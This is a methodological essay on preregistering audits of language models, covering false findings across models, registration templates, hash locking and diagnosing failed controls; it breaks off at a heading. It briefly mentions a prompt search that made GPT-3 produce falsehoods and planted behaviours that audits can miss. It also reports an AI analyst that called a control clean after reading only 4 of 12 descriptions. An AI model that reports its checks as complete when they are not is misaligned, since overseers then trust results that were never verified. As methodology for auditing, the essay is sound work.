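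They ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations. Some configurations nudged the model towards the desired answer, for example by describing the intervention as promising. Others added worked examples, changed the randomness settings or submitted ten items at once. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released. The last row of the table comes from counting all the valid results they published.

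| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% |
| Counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| False findings among all valid results | 12% | 24% |

The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had produced false findings on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 49% to 97%. The registration did not list GPT 5.4 among the earlier models because GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before. This doesn't change the conclusion, since all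 five configurations that produced false findings on GPT 5.3 also failed on Grok 4.20.

The protocol worked fairly well against a researcher who tried harder to game it. If she registered the configuration with the largest false effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of the false findings still failed to carry over. If she restricted eligibility to a single provider, at least half failed to carry over, although the numbers for each provider were small. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false finding in at least one configuration.

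The protocol also has to detect real effects. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected the effect again about as often as the same model did on resampled diaries. The median wait from a randomly chosen date to the next eligible release is only about ten days.

The 73% figures are weaker evidence of differences between models than they seem. In the diary task, a false finding on one model carried over to another 27% of the time, but 24% of all valid results were false findings anyway. A configuration that produced a false finding on one model was therefore barely more likely than any other to produce one on the next, probably because most of these findings were noise. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 diaries about 31% of the time. By the paper's calculation, a result needs to reach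 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 did. Running the same model on new diaries might have exposed as many false findings as switching models did, but Thomas and colleagues made that comparison only for real effects.

The peer-review task is better evidence that some manipulations are more than noise. False findings on that task carried over 26% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 12%. One prompt, which described AI detection as promising and gave rules for unclear cases, produced a false finding on five OpenAI models in a row, from GPT 5 to GPT 5.4. A researcher who had declared only OpenAI's models eligible could have kept reproducing it through four releases, so Thomas and colleagues are right to recommend naming several families of models.

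### When a finding should fail on the next model

In both tasks the language model is a measuring instrument. Whether a person wrote a review in 2020 doesn't depend on which model reads it, so when two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

An audit usually measures the model itself. If the auditor finds a four-point name gap in one version of the screening model and none in the next, both results may be correct, because the developer may have changed the training data or fixed the problem. The applicants the older version rejected still have a complaint. An auditor who confirmed her findings only on the next version would discard true findings about the version employers were using.

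She can still use the protocol for any part of the audit where a model serves as an instrument, such as a second model that scores the first one's answers. It also suits claims about language models in general, which ought to hold for models that don't exist yet. For a claim about one current model, she could register the audit and then test it on job applications not yet written. Testing on new applications will expose a chance finding but not one created by the prompt, because a prompt that nudges the model will nudge it on new applications too. She should therefore register several prompts and report the results from all of them. Baumann and colleagues recommend much the same for text labelling.

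### The case against registration

The most basic objection to registration is that it can't fix a bad study. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it, and that registration does little to improve either. This is clearly true of audits, where registering names that don't signal race won't help, and neither will registering a parser that misreads every answer.

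In *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, a reply to an early version of that paper, Wagenmakers accepts that registration does not make up for weak theory. He defends it for a narrower purpose, stopping researchers from using the same data both to find a hypothesis and to test it. Donkin and Szollosi answer in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that an explanation invented after seeing the data can still face a hard test if it has further consequences that existing observations could contradict. If it survives, they see no reason to care when somebody thought of it. They add that researchers' preferences also shape the question, the design and the interpretation, whether or not the analysis is registered.

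Donkin and Szollosi have a good point about explanations. Suppose the auditor realises only after the run that her name gap might be due to the length of the names. If so, longer names should also do worse within each group, and she can check that in the data she already has. But their argument helps much less with a gap she found by trying 576 versions and keeping the largest, because such a gap may have no further consequences to check. Wagenmakers challenges them to name a psychological theory that allows only one analysis. Audits of language models are probably worse off than psychology in this respect, since no theory determines which prompt or temperature is right.

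In *New paper*, Lakens (2024) more modestly describes registration as a way for others to judge how severe a test was, that is, how likely a claim was to fail the test if the claim was false. This view fits audits well. A registration can just as easily show that a test was weak as that it was severe.

Researchers who study language models have also debated registration. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed bringing it into natural language processing (NLP). *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) replied with a dialogue in which one invented philosopher, Zeny, is in favour and another, Socart, has doubts.

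Socart worries that registration will discourage exploration. He doubts that the researchers who found that a multilingual model could transfer what it had learned between languages with different scripts could have predicted which patterns would be interesting. He also fears that if registered studies earn more trust, supervisors will steer their students towards safe predictions. Zeny replies that exploratory work need not be registered, and that she would welcome a bit more confirmatory work. Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only for confirmatory work where a mistake could do serious harm, such as work on legal or medical systems. An audit meant to clear a hiring system surely belongs in that group. Someone exploring a new model has no reason to register, as long as she doesn't present her findings as the result of a test.

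Registration also takes time. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) asked 355 researchers about it, 299 of whom had registered a study. Most of the experiences and expectations they reported were positive, but the paper's subtitle is "better science but more work". People who choose to register presumably like it more than those who don't, so the survey is weak evidence of how auditors would respond to a requirement.

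Socart's more damaging objection is that researchers can look at the data first and register later. He imagines Hippocrates examining ten wounded soldiers, noticing that head injuries go with memory loss, and registering only that hypothesis as a prediction. Zeny suggests registering before collecting any data, but Socart points out that few papers in the field introduce new datasets. When a model answers in seconds, peeking takes almost no effort and leaves little trace. The best reply is to test on inputs or models that don't exist yet, because this doesn't depend on researchers being honest about what they have seen.

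A cheat could still register dozens of versions privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that the Open Science Framework (OSF), another registry, makes registrations public after an embargo. These measures would be less likely to catch someone who rewords each plan and submits them from several accounts.

Many registrations are also too vague to rule much out. "We will compare recommendations between name groups using appropriate tests" leaves nearly all 576 versions open. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared 53 registrations written on a form that gave little guidance to 53 written on a structured form, which came with detailed instructions and a check for completeness. The structured form restricted researchers' choices more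 (Cliff's delta = 0.49), though neither form closed off every choice. A delta of 0.49 means that, if one registration of each kind is picked at random, the structured one is 49 percentage points more likely to be stricter than looser.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) cites a review of 16 registered psychology papers, which found that researchers often deviated from their plans, and warns that following a faulty plan can be just as bad. An auditor who finds that her registered parser records a 1 for every applicant should fix it. Registration doesn't forbid this, but it lets readers see the change and ask whether she would have looked for the bug if the first result had been the one she wanted.

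## Writing and locking the registration

A registration restricts an auditor only if a stranger can use it to check whether she followed it. The eight fields for the audit of the screening model might look like this, with a vague and a precise entry for each.

| Field | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question and target effect | Is the model biased? | Do recommendation rates for applicants with Black-sounding and White-sounding names differ by 3 percentage points or more? |
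| Model version and access date | The latest version | Version screener-2026-09-14, through the developer's API, 2 to 6 November 2026 |
| Prompts, decoding and repeats | A typical hiring prompt, run several times | The exact prompts in the attached file, temperature 0.7, at most 300 tokens, one answer for each of 5,830 applications per group |
| Parsing and invalid answers | We will exclude unusable answers | The program reads the word after "Decision:". If it finds neither "yes" nor "no", it asks once more, then counts the answer as missing |
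| Controls and pass marks | We will check that the model considers qualifications | The certificate must raise the recommendation rate, with the whole 95% interval above 5 points |
| Main statistic | Differences between the groups | Recommendation rate for White-sounding minus Black-sounding names, over all applicants, with 90% and 95% intervals |
| Interpretation criteria | We will discuss the results in context | The six-cell table of verdicts, with bounds of ±3 points |
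| Permitted amendments | We may adapt the plan if necessary | Until we first compare the groups, we may repair faults that the controls reveal, in a new dated version |

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) asks for the exact model version and the date of access, because a provider can change a model without renaming it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, a study of how language models reason about worlds with unfamiliar laws of physics, Zhang (2026) also checked the version during the run. After every query, Zhang's program compared the version string the provider returned with the registered one and stopped if they differed. The plan specified a temperature of 0. If a provider didn't let users set the temperature, the query would run at the provider's default, and the program would record the value it had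 requested.

The rule for handling invalid answers can determine whether an audit finds a gap. Suppose the screening model recommends half the applicants it decides on, whatever their names, but refuses to decide on 2% of one group and 8% of the other. If the auditor excludes refusals, there is no gap. Counting them as rejections gives rates of 49% and 46%, which is the three-point gap she was looking for. She could defend either rule, so she has to choose one before she knows which group the model refuses more often.

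If another model scores the answers, the registration also needs to include that model's version, its prompt, and a rule for handling disagreements. Zhang used two models from different providers as judges. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs for one of the invented worlds, a person would settle every disputed case.

Evaluators seem to leave out interpretation criteria more often than any other field. In a funding pitch on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the developer of the registration tool PRML describes reading 29 published case studies from an AI testing programme in Singapore. The programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but the developer could work out the decision rule in only 3 of the 29. The developer has a commercial interest in this finding, though the count would probably still be low if other readers disagreed about some of the cases.

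### A complete registration for a customer-service model

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers and issue refunds. An auditor wants to know whether the model treats customers differently when their messages contain errors typical of people who learned English as a second language. Her registration could fit on two pages.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model grant refunds at different rates for the same requests in standard and non-native English? The smallest gap of interest is 5 percentage points. |
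| Model | Version shop-assist-2026-10-01, through the shop's test system, 9 to 13 November 2026. The program stops if the system returns another version string. |
| Messages | 800 refund requests for damaged goods, each in four versions: standard English, non-native English, standard English with a sentence saying that the customer has no photo of the damage, and a second rewording in standard English. The attached file contains all 3,200 texts. |
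| Settings | The shop's own system prompt (attached), temperature 0.7, at most 500 tokens, one answer per message, a new conversation each time, random order. |
| Parsing | If the model calls the shop's refund function, we count a refund. We count any other complete answer as no refund, including refusals, questions and transfers to staff. |
| Invalid answers | We retry empty or cut-off answers twice. If an answer is still invalid, we drop that request from every comparison that uses it. |
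| Manipulation check | The logged inputs must match the file. Two readers who don't know which version is which must each identify the non-native one in at least 90 of 100 random pairs, and find the same facts in at least 95. |
| Positive control | Having no photo must lower the refund rate, with the whole 95% interval for the drop above 10 points. |
| Negative control | The 90% interval for the gap between the two standard versions must lie within ±5 points. |
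| Main statistic | Refund rate for standard English (first version) minus non-native English, with 90% and 95% normal-approximation intervals for paired proportions. Everything else is exploratory. |
| Amendments | Until we calculate the main statistic, we may repair a fault that a control or log reveals. We will date and explain the change and rerun all four versions. After that, any changed analysis is exploratory. |
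| Earlier runs | We tried three versions of the parser on 300 other requests, with and without the photo sentence. We have never sent the model a non-native version. |

The remaining field, the interpretation criteria, has one sentence for every outcome.

| Outcome | Sentence we will publish |
|---|---|
| Run unfinished, or more than 5% of requests lost from any comparison | "We did not collect enough valid answers to draw a conclusion about non-native English." |
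| Manipulation check failed | "The messages did not differ as we intended, so we did not test the effect of non-native English." |
| Positive control failed | "Our procedure did not adequately reproduce a known effect, so we draw no conclusion about non-native English." |
| Negative control failed | "We could not rule out that rewording alone shifts refunds by 5 points, so we draw no conclusion about non-native English." |
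| Checks passed, 90% interval within ±5 points | "For these requests, any gap between standard and non-native English is smaller than 5 points." |
| Checks passed, 90% interval not within ±5, 95% interval above zero | "The model granted refunds less often for requests in non-native English, by [gap] points (95% interval [low] to [high])." |
| Checks passed, 90% interval not within ±5, 95% interval below zero | "The model granted refunds more often for requests in non-native English, by [gap] points (95% interval [low] to [high])." |
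| Checks passed, none of the above | "We could not rule out a gap of up to [limit] points." |

If several checks fail, she publishes the sentence for each. She also publishes the measured gap whatever happens.

The 10-point floor comes from the pilot, in which she read the answers herself and found that refunds fell by about 20 points when the customer had no photo. As with the certificate, the floor is half the expected effect.

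The sample size assumes that the two versions of a request receive different decisions 15% of the time. With 800 pairs, the auditor has about a 95% chance of reaching the right verdict if the true gap is zero or five points. The last row of the table should rarely apply unless the decisions differ more often than she expects. But if the true gap is about 2.7 points, she would declare a difference half the time and "smaller than 5 points" the other half, so readers should look at the interval as well as the verdict.

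### PREP-Eval, a protocol for the whole project

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a six-phase protocol modelled on one that data-mining projects have used since the 1990s. In the first three phases, the evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and analysis, and write a project plan, which they register at the end of the third phase. They collect the data in the fourth phase and analyse them in the fifth. In the sixth, they draw conclusions and file a final report alongside the original plan, explaining every deviation. Each phase comes with checklists, and the protocol is aimed mainly at small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations.

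Carro and colleagues work through six examples:

- a search for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements
- fairness in negotiations between AI agents
- a customer-service agent
- a method for generating more varied test prompts
- language models that use knowledge about their own abilities
- a choice between two face-recognition systems

The last is hypothetical, and the other five apply the protocol to already published studies. They illustrate the forms, but they can't show that the protocol improves an evaluation.

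The customer-service example is much looser than the registration above. It concerns CHOPS, an agent that students at Tsinghua University built to look up customer records and carry out requests. The plan lists the measures (accuracy on two kinds of task, and the amount of text the agent reads and writes) and the rival designs for comparison, but its wording leaves the conclusion open in two places. The measures must "reliably assess" whether CHOPS outperforms the rival designs, but the plan doesn't specify how large an advantage would count. The team will also "consider" a follow-up experiment if the first gives "meaningful results".

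The GPT-3 example shows that a criterion is easier to check when it has a number. The goals were to raise the share of false completions from about 30% to above 70%, with prompts of "some diversity". The prompts reached 74%, but they were mostly about American politics and Russia, and Carro and colleagues report doubts about their diversity. The plan included no measure of diversity, so nobody can tell whether the prompts met that goal. The numerical goal is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether the estimate or the whole 95% interval has to exceed 70%. With 100 prompts, the interval for 74% runs from roughly 65% to 82%. Nobody registered the original study, so readers can't check that the 70% target came before the 74% result.

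Another weakness is in the fifth phase, where evaluators explore the data before running the planned analysis and may revise the plan if they find something unexpected. They have to document the revision, but by then they may know which way it moves the result. An auditor following the protocol should hide the two groups' labels during this exploration, or report both the original and the revised analysis.

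Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol for projects with very short timelines, purely exploratory work, and routine evaluations with settled methods. They consider it most valuable when others will rely on the results as evidence, as with an audit.

### Registering experiments that cost almost nothing

Vaccaro argues that registration should become standard for behavioural experiments on AI systems. Running another version of an AI study takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can try more versions than they could in a study on people, where each new version means recruiting and paying more participants.

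To show how much the choice can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The test had 2,430 versions, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the index used to measure anchoring. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

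The demonstration probably overstates the problem a little. Some of the spread must be real, because models differ and a distant anchor may well work differently from a close one. A researcher who reported results for one model and one kind of anchor, and limited her claim to those, would not mislead anyone. The spread is a problem when she bases a general claim on a few versions she selected after seeing the results.

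Vaccaro's proposed template covers the same topics as the eight fields and adds a history of the pilot work, a commitment to share outputs and code, and a declaration that data collection hasn't begun. A researcher who wants to show that a finding holds across several prompts or models must list them all beforehand and report every one. As Vaccaro describes it, the template has no field for a positive control, so an auditor has to add one.

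Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, doubt that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make hidden searches easier, which increases the need for registration. Vaccaro is right about searches, but the economists also have a point, because anyone who doubts a cheap result can rerun the experiment. In an audit, outsiders can do this only if they have access to the same model, and they often can't access the one a shop or an employer is running.

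Vaccaro rejects the related objection that publishing the code would be enough, because the code reproduces only the version that the researcher kept. Critics would have to search for the other versions at their own expense, although the researcher already knows what she tried.

### Three ways to lock the document

The auditor can lock her registration by filing it with a public registry, committing it to a version-control system such as Git, or publishing its hash. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash.

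| Method | What it proves about timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The document existed in this form on the registry's date | Readers have to trust the registry, and the auditor can often keep the document private at first |
| Version-control commit | The order of the recorded changes, if nobody has rewritten the history | The dates come from the auditor's own computer, and she can rewrite the history |
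| Published hash | The file existed by the time the hash appeared | She could publish twenty hashes and later release only the file that suits her |

A registry is the best choice for most audits because a third party controls the date and anyone can eventually read the document. A hash suits an audit whose prompts must stay secret until the run ends, for instance because the developer could train the model on them.

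For each invented world, Zhang put the predictions, the pass criteria, the exact prompts and the scripts for judging the answers in one file. Zhang then wrote a hash of this content into the file's header and marked the version with a Git tag. At every later commit, a program recalculated the hash and rejected the commit if the two hashes didn't match. This reliably stops careless edits. Someone who changes the criteria on purpose can also update the hash in the header, and Zhang relies on the Git history to reveal that. The repository's owner can rewrite the history, so the auditor should also post the hash somewhere she doesn't control.

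PRML automates this last step. It puts nine fields into a file, calculates the hash and gets a timestamp for it from an independent authority. In the Manifund pitch, its developer claims that the tool proves the criteria came first, not that the result is correct. This claim is slightly too strong, because the developer also admits that PRML cannot yet tie the locked criteria to a particular run. For now, the timestamp proves when the criteria existed but not that the run came later.

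None of these methods proves that the auditor ran no tests before registering. She could try fifty prompts on Monday, register the best one on Tuesday and run it again on Wednesday, and each method would correctly show that she registered before Wednesday's run. Vaccaro's declaration helps a little, since an auditor who hides Monday's runs then has to make a false statement. The provider's usage records for her account would be better evidence, although she could have used another account. The evidence is most convincing when someone else controls access to the model or the test messages and releases them only after she registers. Registering before a model is released achieves the same thing.

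### Outcomes the researcher did not want

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows how writing down possible outcomes in advance can bind a researcher. Pinto tested whether steering a model's behaviour takes the same strength when the model works as an agent as it does in ordinary chat. Before each paid experiment, a registration listed the possible verdicts, including the unwelcome ones. The experiments produced two verdicts that Pinto would have preferred to avoid.

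One concerned a formula for predicting how far the required strength would shift. Its average error across four model families was 0.28, about a tenth of the 2.96 for a published alternative. But the 95% intervals (0.23 to 4.86 and 0.65 to 7.16) overlapped, so the registered verdict was to stop rather than claim success. That caution proved justified when the next model family showed a clearly negative shift, after Pinto had registered a prediction that it would be positive.

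The other unwelcome verdict stopped Pinto from testing whether changing the format of the agent's instructions causes the shift. A free preliminary check found nothing usable in any of the six settings it covered, so the planning program blocked the experiment. The paper therefore makes no causal claim about the format.

Pinto also discovered that a written outcome can be impossible to reach. A search of the project's 299 registered decision rules found two, both from a finished study, that had no code to produce either verdict. Pinto wrote the missing code after seeing the data. Another rule required a model to show a large enough effect and to beat random steering, but the second check never ran. An auditor can prevent this by running her analysis program on invented results before she locks the plan. The customer-service audit needs eight invented datasets, one for each sentence.

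### Amending the plan

If a registered criterion turns out to be faulty, Zhang leaves the file unedited and creates a new version with its own hash and tag. Zhang flags the change in any results that use the new version. The old version remains the reference for the experiments that ran under it.

Such a record makes a change visible, but the change can still do harm. PRML's developer had promised to stop development unless another software framework adopted the tool by 1 December 2026. In August, the developer published a correction that moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and added other ways to pass, such as one paid contract. Publishing the correction was commendable, but the new terms make the test easier to pass. How far readers should trust an amendment depends largely on what the auditor knew when she made it.

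The customer-service registration allows repairs only until the auditor calculates the main statistic. If the photo control fails on the first day and she finds that the system cut off long messages, she can fix the limit without knowing how the fix will affect the language gap. If she finds the same fault a week after seeing the gap, she should still fix it, but she should publish the results from before and after the fix and confirm the new result on fresh requests.

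### Registering after a pilot or with some data already seen

Carro and colleagues have researchers register before the pilot and record everything the pilot changes. Vaccaro has them register after the pilot and disclose how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. Registering first leaves better evidence, because readers can compare the original and revised plans instead of relying on the researcher's memory. But a plan written before anyone has seen the model's answers will need so many changes that few people will read them all. A sensible compromise is to file a short dated note before the pilot, stating the question and the number of pilot requests, and the full registration afterwards.

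The auditor can also design the pilot so that she learns nothing from it about the target effect. In the customer-service audit, she developed the parser on the photo comparison alone, so she could not have tuned it to enlarge or shrink a language gap she had not yet seen.

If the pilot includes the target comparison, its data should stay out of the final analysis. Suppose she tries ten prompts on 200 pairs, keeps the one with the largest gap in the direction she expects, and adds those 200 pairs to 600 new ones. If language has no effect and the ten results are independent, her chance of finding a significant gap in that direction rises from 2.5% to about 10%. If she instead tests the chosen prompt on 800 new pairs, the chance stays at 2.5%.

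Some designs have to depend on the pilot's results. Vaccaro allows this if the researcher registers the rule first, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. The shop's auditor could register a rule to use requests with weaker evidence of damage if the model refunds more than 90% of the pilot requests.

If an auditor decides to register only after seeing part of the data, what she should do depends on what she saw. If she read 100 answers while fixing the parser, she can replace those requests with new ones. If she saw only the overall refund rate, this does little harm, because that figure doesn't show which choices would widen the gap, but she should still disclose that she saw it. If she has seen the gap itself, she can still register a further test on new requests, but her analysis of the old ones remains exploratory.

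If she can't get new data, for example because she is studying last year's real refund decisions, a colleague can set aside a random half of the records before she looks at any. She explores the other half, registers one analysis and runs it on the half that was set aside. The registered analysis then uses only half the sample, so she should check beforehand that this is large enough. If everyone involved has already seen all the records, she can follow Pinto, who labelled one audit of the project's own controls as post-data and described another study as a planned analysis of already public data.

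## Finding the fault when the control fails

Suppose the certificate control fails: the auditor expected the certificate to raise the screening model's recommendation rate by ten percentage points, but with 5,830 applications per arm she measures a rise of one point (95% interval −0.8 to 2.8). Chance can hardly explain a shortfall that large, and adding applications would only make the estimate more precise. She has to find out which part of the audit is broken, or whether the certificate affects this model's recommendations at all.

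Six questions cover the likely faults. She should take them in order, because a fault at one step makes the tests of later steps hard to interpret. If she has kept good logs, the first four need almost no new queries. (An endpoint is the address at which a provider runs a model for its customers.)

| Question | Cheapest test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Did the change reach the model? | Compare the exact text sent for 20 pairs | The two versions are identical |
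| Did the model finish its answer? | Count the recorded reasons why answers ended | Many answers stop at the token limit |
| Did the parser read the answer? | Read 50 raw answers beside the recorded decisions | The records don't match the answers |
| Can the scorer register the effect? | Score invented answers with a known difference | The score doesn't change as it should |
| Is the endpoint stable? | Send 100 identical requests twice | Decisions differ more often than the sample-size plan assumed |
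| Does the known effect still exist in this model version? | Run the control on the version that first showed the effect | The old version shows it and the new one doesn't |

If an error affects 5% of the raw answers, reading fifty of them gives her a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. She should finish the list even after she finds a fault, since several can occur together. She should work only with the control's data, so that she doesn't see the name gap while deciding what to repair.

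### Did the change reach the model?

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe the faults they found in their own work. They checked five safety benchmarks by editing 200 questions from each and giving them to two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Scores should change little when an edit affects only format or wording, and a lot when it reverses what the question tests.

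One edit changed the labels on the answer options. The researchers had updated the program that originally wrote the prompts, but their new scoring program built its own prompts in a separate file, without the edit. On two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, the change was missing from 100% of the scorer's prompts. The same check on the older program's prompts had found it missing from only 0.2% and 1.8%. An auditor should therefore compare the texts just before they enter the model.

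Li and colleagues later fixed this fault and propose accepting an audit only if fewer than 20% of its changes go missing. That limit is too lenient for the name comparison, where losing 20% of every effect cuts the power from 90% to 74%.

Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, checked more thoroughly after an unexpected null result. They had tested whether background information helps two commercial systems transcribe 19 cassette sides of interviews from the 1970s and 1980s. The background included the speakers' names, a short biography and 34 local names and terms. For OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the median word error rate (WER) rose by 0.6 points (95% interval −1.1 to 1.0), though they had expected it to fall.

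The obvious suspicion was that the background had never reached the systems. The check had five parts:

- The experiment built its prompts with the same code as the transcription tool that people actually used.
- A sample prompt contained the names, the biography and the list of terms.
- The code attached the prompt to every request.
- The researchers rebuilt all 420 prompts, and their lengths matched the logged lengths every time.
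- On one interview's recordings, labels with the speakers' names and the rare word "hostler" appeared in the transcripts only when the systems had received the background.

The matching lengths are weaker evidence than they seem, because two different prompts can have the same length and the program had not saved the text. The transcripts are the best evidence, since they show that the systems used what they received. In the screening audit, the requests are saved, so there is no need to compare lengths. A few extra queries asking the model to list the applicant's qualifications can show whether it read the certificate.

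If the known effect is a planted behaviour, the equivalent check is whether the training worked. Even if it did, the audit may miss much of the effect. In *CleanScore*, between about half and all of the effect did not show up in an audit based on paraphrased questions.

### Did the model finish, and did the parser read the answer?

The registration for the screening audit limits each answer to 300 tokens, and the parser reads the word after "Decision:". If the model discusses the certificate at length and runs out of tokens before stating a decision, its answer counts as missing. Providers usually return a code that gives the reason an answer ended, so the auditor can count the cut-off answers in a minute or two.

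She should also check the answers' lengths, because a provider's documentation can be wrong. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested how several providers handle request settings. In one case, the output exceeded a documented token limit 39-fold.

A parser can count answers it fails to read as wrong. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues' first parser could read only 44% of the answers and counted the other 56% as incorrect. When a format edit altered how the model phrased its answers, the score changed because the parser could read more or fewer of them.

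Even a parser that rarely fails can distort a comparison. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a language model play a text adventure and report whether it had completed its quest. A second model, the parser, translated the player's messages into game commands. When the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", the parser recorded a decision to stop and a claim of success.

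Bronder compared three narration styles by how often the player claimed that the quest was complete or impossible. In 11 of the 256 games that ended with a decision to stop, it was unclear whether the player had made that decision. That is only 4%, but five of the 11 games used the heroic narration style, and excluding the doubtful games moved that style from joint first to last.

An auditor can also miss a fault by reading only some of the answers. In a trial run, Bronder's lead analyst, itself an AI system, checked a control group in which the narrator had no special style. The narrator described the player's remaining budget as the light of a lantern, which was supposed to match the true figure. The analyst called the control clean after reading the first 4 of about 12 descriptions. An independent audit of the full set found that the later descriptions drifted from the true figure.

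Bronder repaired the detector before the main experiment and treated the supposedly clean group as a baseline with some drift of its own. In the main experiment, that group had 117 descriptions that contradicted the true budget, while the three groups with a special style had 149, 92 and 47. Because the baseline can drift too, an auditor who samples 50 answers should take them from the beginning, middle and end of the run.

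### Can the scorer register the effect?

The auditor can invent 100 answers in which the certificate raises the recommendation rate by ten points and check whether her program reports ten. This also catches a reversed scale, such as the one in Li and colleagues' first scoring method for CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for stereotypes. Their program counted the more stereotypical sentence in each pair as the correct answer, so Mistral's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness.

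A scorer can work as intended and still miss the effect being tested. In Cochran and colleagues' study, the background did change the transcripts. In a later analysis, gpt-4o-transcribe's error rate on the listed words fell from 23.7% to 22.0% with it. But these words made up only 4.6% of the total, so the improvement lowered WER by only about 0.08 points (1.7 × 0.046). The background also prompted the systems to label the speakers by name, but the scoring program removed all speaker labels before counting errors. Scoring the listed words and the labels separately would have been a much better test of what the background does.

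Zhu and Zhang wanted a language model to judge, from partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, which solutions would turn out correct. When they repeated a request, the probability it gave typically changed by less than 0.01. But its rankings of the four solutions to each problem had a median correlation of only 0.40 with its earlier rankings, below the registered pass mark of 0.90. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was hardly anything to rank.

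More samples per judgement would not have helped. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version with 500 samples per judgement, which would have taken 748,000 queries, and it never passed in 500 simulated runs. They needed problems with a mix of right and wrong solutions.

### Do identical requests get the same answer?

For their second attempt, Zhu and Zhang had a model rank ten candidates at once. They sent 100 requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same 100 again. The plan required 99% of the rankings to match, but only 78% did. Nothing in the records explained the difference, because the model name, the reason each answer ended and the other recorded details were the same both times.

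They first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight. To test this, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. Rankings from the same day agreed 80.5% of the time and rankings from different days agreed 80.0% of the time, so the delay made no real difference. Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. Four providers had median same-day agreement between 74% and 88%.

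One possible cause is that a provider processes many customers' requests together, which can introduce small numerical differences that change a close decision. Zhu and Zhang tested this on a model they ran themselves, with software designed to prevent the problem. Valid rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. So a busy server can cause instability of this size, although that doesn't prove it was the cause at the four providers.

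Requiring ten candidates to return in exactly the same order is a strict test, since one swap between neighbours counts as a failure. In the original 100 repeats, the top candidate stayed the same 95% of the time, and the order of any two candidates stayed the same 98.6% of the time. Results may be far more stable in an audit that uses only yes-or-no decisions, so the auditor should measure stability on her own output. The test is cheap, as Zhu and Zhang paid about 0.30 yuan, or roughly four US cents, for their 100 next-day requests.

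Unstable answers don't create a gap between groups if they affect both equally, but they add noise. Suppose the auditor sent each application in two versions and planned 1,160 pairs, assuming the two versions would get different decisions 10% of the time. If the model changes its decision on 20% of identical applications, her power to detect a three-point gap falls from 90% to at most about 63%. She would need around 2,320 pairs or several answers per application.

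A single repeat may also be too few. Bronder ran four games ten times each with the same settings, and in one of them the player declared the quest complete six times and impossible four times. Cochran and colleagues transcribed four cassette sides five more times. The background changed gpt-4o-transcribe's word error rate by anywhere from −10 to +25 points, so one transcription per side could not reliably reveal an effect of 0.6 points.

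### Does the known effect still exist?

If the first five checks find nothing, the auditor should question whether the known effect is still there, or ever was. She can run the control on the model version that originally showed the effect, if that version is still available. If the old version responds to the certificate and the new one doesn't, her procedure works and the model has changed. If neither responds, the original finding may have been wrong, or the procedure may have a fault she has missed.

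She can identify the version she is testing from the version string logged with each answer, but not from an undated model name. Zhu and Zhang report that one provider withdrew all its undated names in mid-2026.

Cochran and colleagues had reason to expect an effect because, in an earlier study by Cochran, prompts about air traffic control had roughly halved the error rate of two small transcription models. The new study used larger, newer models and replaced the air traffic recordings with old interviews. The effect may have disappeared because the newer models can already transcribe most of the vocabulary without help, or because a list of terms can't fix poor sound. Running the newer models on the air traffic recordings would help separate these explanations.

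If the effect no longer exists, the control can't pass, however well the audit works. The auditor then has to find another known effect and register it as a new control.

### A repair can add a fault

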